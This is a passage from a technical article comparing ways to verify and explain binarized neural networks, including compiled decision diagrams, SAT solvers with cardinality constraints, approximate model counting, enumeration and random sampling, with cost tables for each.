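| x1 | 3/16 | 5/16 |
| x2 | 3/16 | 5/16 |
| x3 | 1/16 | −1/16 |
| x4 | 1/16 | −1/16 |

Both columns add up to 1/2, because the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2. On 1101, x3 and x4 occur in no sufficient reason, but their scores are not zero. Fixing only these two lowers the probability of output 1 from 1/2 to 1/4. The scores measure how a feature shifts the average output over other inputs, so they do not show whether the decision on this input depends on the feature.

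For each of n features, the SHAP-score formula sums over 2^(n−1) sets of the other features. Computing the scores is #P-hard for several kinds of classifier, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), gave a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic and decomposable circuits, which requires the features to be independent.

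The weights depend only on the size of S, so a program does not need every v(S) separately. For each gate, it can store a list whose entry k is the sum, over all sets S of k features below the gate, of the probability that the gate is true when S is fixed:

- For a literal, entry 0 is its probability, and entry 1 is 1 if the literal is true on the input and 0 otherwise.
- At an or-gate, determinism lets the program add the lists, as in counting. Both parts must mention the same features, so that the set sizes match.
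- At an and-gate, decomposability lets it multiply probabilities. A set of k features splits into i features on one side and k − i on the other, and the program adds the products over all i.

For the subfunction "x3 = x4" and the input 1111, the literals x3 and x4 each have the list (1/2, 1), so their conjunction has (1/4, 1, 1). The literals ¬x3 and ¬x4 each have (1/2, 0), so their conjunction has (1/4, 0, 0). The or-gate adds the two conjunctions' lists to get (1/2, 1, 1). To score a feature, the program runs this pass once with the feature fixed to 1 and once with it fixed to 0. Each gate takes at most about n² multiplications per pass.

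Bertossi and León tested the algorithm on their compiled housing network, which has 13 binary features. They computed the scores of all 13 features for up to 100 inputs, treating all 8,192 possible inputs as equally likely. Running the algorithm on the circuit gave the same scores as evaluating the formula with the network as a black box. For 100 inputs, the algorithm took 4.2 minutes, not counting the 1.3 hours of compilation, and the black-box evaluation took 7.7 hours.

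The black-box method was much slower than it had to be. Bertossi and León had already computed the network's output on all 8,192 inputs. From these outputs, a program can compute v(S) for every set S in a fraction of a second, with 13 · 4,096 = 53,248 additions per explained input, by reusing the sums for smaller groups of inputs in the sums for larger ones. The 110-fold speedup over this method is therefore weak evidence that the circuit algorithm is faster on small networks. The algorithm would be most useful on networks with too many inputs to enumerate.

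Impossible inputs also affect the scores. Five of the 13 bits encode a block's location relative to the ocean, and exactly one of them is 1 for any real block. Only 5 · 2^8 = 1,280 of the 8,192 inputs meet this condition, so 84% of the inputs in each average cannot occur. Bertossi and León acknowledge that a uniform distribution ignores dependencies between features. The algorithm also accepts a different probability for each bit, but no choice of independent probabilities can ensure that exactly one location bit is 1 while leaving all five locations possible.

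Treating the location as one feature with five values would remove this dependency. If an OBDD tests the five bits consecutively, a single five-way branch can replace them, and the same kind of pass would work on the resulting diagram. Dependencies between different features, such as the number of rooms and the number of households in a block, would remain.

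## When compiling once beats solving each query

Let C be the time it takes to compile a network, q the time for one query on the finished diagram, and s the time for the same query without a diagram. Then N queries take C + N·q seconds with compilation and N·s seconds without it. The two totals are equal at the break-even number

N = C/(s − q).

If q is as large as s or larger, there is no break-even number, and compiling never pays off.

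### What a query on a large diagram costs

The 36:15:10:10 network took 10,925 seconds to compile over all its inputs on one core. If queries on the diagram took no time, compiling would save time overall after about 1.09 million queries compared with a solver that needs 0.01 seconds per query, or after 10,925 queries compared with one that needs one second.

But queries take time, and this network's ten class diagrams have about 15 million nodes each. Zhang and colleagues' counting pass on diagrams with about 870,000 nodes took 4.56 seconds with the CUDD library and 0.46 seconds with one Sylvan worker. At the same speed per node, one count on a 15-million-node diagram would take about 80 seconds with CUDD and 8 seconds with Sylvan. A program that keeps the nodes in a plain array might need only 10 nanoseconds per node, or 0.15 seconds per pass. The table gives the break-even number for three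 values of q.

| Time per query without a diagram | q = 0 | q = 0.15 s | q = 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1,092,500 | never | never |
| 1 s | 10,925 | about 12,900 | never |
| 60 s | 182 | 183 | 210 |

Compiled circuits for other kinds of formula can be slow to query too. Lagniez and Lonca tried to draw 10,000 reproducible random solutions from each of 1,254 compiled circuits, with a limit of one hour per circuit. With light preprocessing before compilation, 391 circuits exceeded the limit, compared with 173 with stronger preprocessing.

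The formula also applies only if compilation succeeds. If we include the time spent on the six timeouts at radius 4, the four usable diagrams of the 784:100:10 network took about 15 hours each.

If a diagram covers only one Hamming ball, the number of queries N includes only queries about that ball. Checking whether each of 10,000 test images is robust takes one query per ball, so compiling is worthwhile only if the compile time C is less than the solver's time per query s. At radius 4, a solver would beat compilation if it answered within 6.6 seconds on the 784:30:50:50:50:10 network, or within 653 seconds on the 100:100:10 network.

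### SAT solvers on robustness queries

Narodytska and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translated BNNs into Boolean formulas and used SAT solvers to check them. Such formulas can be very large; a translation that Zhang and colleagues tested produced 5.8 million variables and 9.5 million clauses for the 784:50:50:50:50:10 network and a ball of radius 2.

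Jia and Rinard (2020) avoid the translation in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. Their solver, MiniSatCS, accepts cardinality constraints directly, including constraints whose truth value is a variable, as in "h1 is 1 exactly when at least three of x1 to x4 are 1". The network above then needs only about 210 constraints: 200 for the hidden neurons, nine to compare class scores and one for the ball.

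For each constraint, MiniSatCS counts the literals already assigned true and those already assigned false. In the example, once two of the four inputs are 0, the solver can set h1 to 0. If it has already set h1 to 1 and one input is 0, the other three inputs must be 1. With clauses, the solver would have to derive the same facts through many auxiliary variables.

Jia and Rinard also consider two alternatives. One is the cardinality network, a more compact translation that needs on the order of n·log²k clauses to encode "at least k of n". For at least 392 of 784 literals, that is about 58,000 times a constant, compared with 770,280 clauses at five per grid node. The other is a solver for linear inequalities over bits, where two inequalities describe the neuron h1: x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 3·h1 and x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≤ 2 + 2·h1.

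*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) adds native BNN constraints to a more modern solver, which also handles parity constraints, and produces proofs that a separate program can check. Verifiers that approximate the range of each neuron scale to much larger networks, but the paper argues for proofs because tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly returned wrong conclusions.

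Zhang and colleagues compared their diagrams with the learning method and an approximate counter, but not with a solver that answers only yes or no. However, a few of their tests of the learning method amount to yes-or-no queries. When a network gives every input in a ball the same label, the learned diagram is a single leaf, and the SAT solver only has to prove that no input in the ball gets the other label. The table shows these cases for Shih's BNN with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons.

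| Image | Radius | Learning method (SAT), seconds | Compiling block by block, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 1 | 0.18 | under 0.01 |
| zero | 3 | 0.48 | under 0.01 |
| zero | 5 | 1.66 | under 0.01 |
| eight | 4 | 1.30 | 0.01 |

Compiling is faster here even for a single query. But five hidden neurons are an ideal case for the block method, and the solver worked on ordinary clauses. A solver with native constraints would probably narrow the gap. On wide layers, compilation runs out of time or memory, and a solver may be the only exact method that finishes.

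### Reusing work without compiling

Many SAT solvers are incremental, meaning they keep learned clauses from one query to the next. The user loads the network once and passes the details of each query, such as the image's pixel values, as temporary assumptions. Every clause the solver learns follows from the network alone, so it remains valid for all later images.

Incremental solving suits explanations especially well because consecutive queries in a search for a sufficient reason differ in only one or two assumptions. When the solver proves that no counterexample exists, it can also report which assumptions the proof used. The search can then drop all the other features at once, which may save hundreds of solver runs on a 256-pixel image.

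Incremental solving lowers s, the solver's time per query, and so raises the break-even number of queries. If it halved s from 1 to 0.5 seconds, compiling the 36-input network would take at least 21,850 queries to break even. Even when the solver reuses earlier work, the next query may be hard, whereas a pass over a finished diagram always takes time proportional to its size.

A compiled network that covers all inputs is more likely to beat a solver, because every image adds to N. Shi and colleagues built SDDs for 256-pixel images, the smallest with only 203 nodes, so q is close to zero. If compiling one took an hour and a solver needed one second per run, at 256 runs per explanation, compiling would save time after 15 explained images. If each run took only 0.01 seconds, it would save time after about 1,400.

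### Exact and approximate counting

Compilation saves time after fewer queries when the queries are counting rather than yes/no, because a compiler such as d4 only records the search that an exact model counter performs anyway. The compilation time C is then close to s, the time to solve one query, so the break-even number of queries is only slightly above 1 if a pass over the circuit is fast. Recording the search is therefore the better choice even for two counting queries on the same formula, provided that the circuit fits in memory.

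An approximate counter estimates the number of solutions instead. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) presented NPAQ, a tool that does this for BNNs, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. NPAQ translates the neurons' cardinality constraints into clauses through cardinality networks. They show that this translation preserves the number of solutions. The approximate counter then adds random parity constraints, such as "an odd number of x2, x5 and x9 are 1". Each one removes about half of the solutions. When few enough remain, the solver lists them, and the counter doubles their number once for every parity constraint it added.

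The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. Zhang and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, as Baluta and colleagues had, so the estimate should lie between 56% and 180% of the true count with at least 80% probability.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ on four networks, ten images and radii of 2 to 4. BDD4BNN finished all 120 tasks, while NPAQ ran out of time on five. Averaged over the images, BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast. Of NPAQ's 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within its stated error range, 19 were too high and seven were too low.

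Zhang and colleagues note that 77% is less than the promised 80%, but the difference is too small to show that the guarantee failed. If every estimate had exactly an 80% chance of being in range, 92 would be in range on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3, and 89 or fewer would be in range more than a quarter of the time. The data are compatible with a true rate of about 69% to 84%.

A more serious flaw in the comparison is that BDD4BNN counted label changes relative to the true digit, while NPAQ counted them relative to the network's prediction. The network misclassified the original image in 42 of the 120 tasks, which is more than enough to account for all 26 misses. Zhang and colleagues also report an impossible average of 97% adversarial inputs for the 100:100:50:10 network at radius 4. Their safe distances imply at most 3% for the images of a 2 and a 4, so the average can't exceed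 90%.

They repeated the comparison in 2023 with the same definition for both tools and 30 images per network. BNNQuanalyst finished all 360 tasks and NPAQ finished 294. All 294 NPAQ estimates were within 20% of the true count, much closer than its guarantee requires. The table shows average times for the tasks that NPAQ finished.

| Network | Radius | NPAQ, seconds | BNNQuanalyst on one core, seconds | Error of NPAQ's average |
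|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:100:10 | 2 | 317 | 0.79 | 0.6% |
| 100:100:10 | 3 | 1,143 | 21.8 | 4.4% |
| 100:100:10 | 4 | 4,090 | 707 | 1.9% |
| 784:50:50:50:50:10 | 2 | 14,355 (14 timeouts) | 8.9 | 7.4% |
| 784:50:50:50:50:10 | 3 | 20,029 (23 timeouts) | 10.7 | none (both found 0) |

On the first network, compiling is 400 times as fast as NPAQ at radius 2 but less than 6 times as fast at radius 4. NPAQ's time grows about 3.6-fold with each step in radius. If that growth continued, NPAQ would need about 14,600 seconds at radius 5. Compiling at that radius on one core took an average of 17,156 seconds for the eight images that finished. Beyond radius 5, NPAQ's approximate counting would probably be faster on this network, unless the compiler used many cores. With 39 workers, compiling at radius 5 took 734 seconds.

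Zhang and colleagues also tried to combine the methods by turning finished diagrams into clauses for NPAQ's counter. For an image of a zero and the 100:100:10 network, this cut the counting time from 311 to 147 seconds at radius 2 but raised it from 867 to 9,182 seconds at radius 3. Counting directly on the diagram took under 0.01 seconds in both cases, so there would be little reason to combine the methods.

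### Simply running the network

Neither comparison includes the simplest method, which is to run the network on every input in the region and count how many get each label. A strict BNN runs very fast because a neuron can process 64 inputs with two instructions, an XOR that compares them with the weights and another that counts the 1s in the result.

The enumeration times below are calculated, assuming one core and 2 nanoseconds for each group of up to 64 inputs that a neuron reads. At that rate, the 100:100:10 network takes 0.44 microseconds per input, and the 784:30:50:50:50:10 network takes 1.1 microseconds. The compilation times are measured averages for one core.

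| Network | Region | Inputs | Enumeration (estimate) | Compilation (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:100:10 | radius 4 | 4.09 million | 1.8 s | 653 s |
| 100:100:10 | radius 5 | 79 million | 35 s | 17,399 s (one timeout) |
| 100:100:10 | radius 6 | 1.3 billion | 9 minutes | out of memory on all ten images |
| 100:100:10 | 25 free pixels | 34 million | 15 s | 7,916 s |
| 784:30:50:50:50:10 | radius 2 | 307,721 | 0.3 s | 5.5 s |
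| 784:30:50:50:50:10 | radius 3 | 80 million | 88 s | 5.7 s |
| 784:30:50:50:50:10 | radius 4 | 15.7 billion | 4.8 hours | 6.6 s |
| 784:30:50:50:50:10 | radius 6 | 3.2 · 10^14 | 11 years | 238 s |
| 36:15:10:10 | all inputs | 69 billion | 80 minutes | 10,925 s |

For the 100:100:10 network, enumeration is faster at every radius. At radius 4, it would still be faster if the network took 150 microseconds per input, more than 300 times the estimate. Enumeration is also exact, unlike NPAQ, which took over an hour for the same region.

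Enumeration shares the main benefit of compiling, because its labels can be kept for later questions. For the ball of radius 4, a table with one byte per label takes 4 MB, while the diagrams have about 1.6 million nodes and take 19 MB at 12 bytes per node.

With 784 inputs and a narrow first layer, enumeration is faster at radius 2, but compiling is faster at radius 3. Each step in radius multiplies the number of inputs in the ball by about 200, while the number of ways the first layer's 30 neurons can respond grows far more slowly. Updating the first layer's counts when a single pixel changes would make enumeration only about three times as fast. Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence for compiling therefore comes from their 784-input networks at radius 3 and above, since their 100-input networks are small enough to enumerate.

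For the 36-input network, enumerating every input once takes less time than compiling on one core, but a table of all the labels would fill 69 GB at one byte each, while the diagrams take about 2 GB. Without such a table, each new question would take another 80 minutes, and compiling would take less total time from the third question on. With 39 workers on 20 cores, compiling took 111 seconds, about half the time enumeration would take on all 20 cores.

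When an estimate is enough, the program can run the network on a random sample of inputs. For the 100:100:10 network, about 24% of the inputs in the radius-4 balls were adversarial. Estimating this share from 10,000 random inputs takes a few milliseconds and has a typical relative error of 1.8%, about the same as NPAQ's.

Sampling takes longer when violations are rare. The 784:30:50:50:50:10 network labels about 1 in 22,000 images near a particular 5 as a 1. Estimating that share to within about 10% requires 2.2 million samples and takes 2.4 seconds. For a violation that occurs once in a billion inputs, the same precision would take about 30 hours, while compilation takes 6.6 seconds and gives the exact count. Finding no violations in a sample also doesn't prove that none exist. NPAQ bounds its error relative to the true count, so its guarantee also holds for rare violations.

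### Choosing a method

The limits in the table are rough, because they come from a few small networks and, for enumeration, from an estimated speed.

| Query | Number of queries | Network and region | Method the evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this image robust? | one per image | first layer of up to about 50 neurons, small ball | compile the ball |
| Is this image robust? | one per image | wide layers, ball too large to enumerate | SAT solver with native cardinality constraints |
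| How many inputs get each label? | any number | up to about a billion inputs in the region | enumerate and keep the labels |
| How many inputs get each label? | any number | larger region, first layer of up to about 50 neurons | compile the ball |
| Roughly how common are violations? | one per region | any network, violations not too rare | random samples |
| Roughly how many violations are there? | one per region | wide layers, large region, rare violations | approximate model counter |
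| Why this decision, and what would change it? | hundreds of solver runs per image, a few images | any network too large to compile | incremental SAT solver |
| Explanations and flip distances for any image | thousands | small filters, or few inputs and narrow layers | compile over all inputs |
| Exact average robustness over all inputs | one | small filters, too many inputs to enumerate | compile over all inputs, if the conjunctions stay small |
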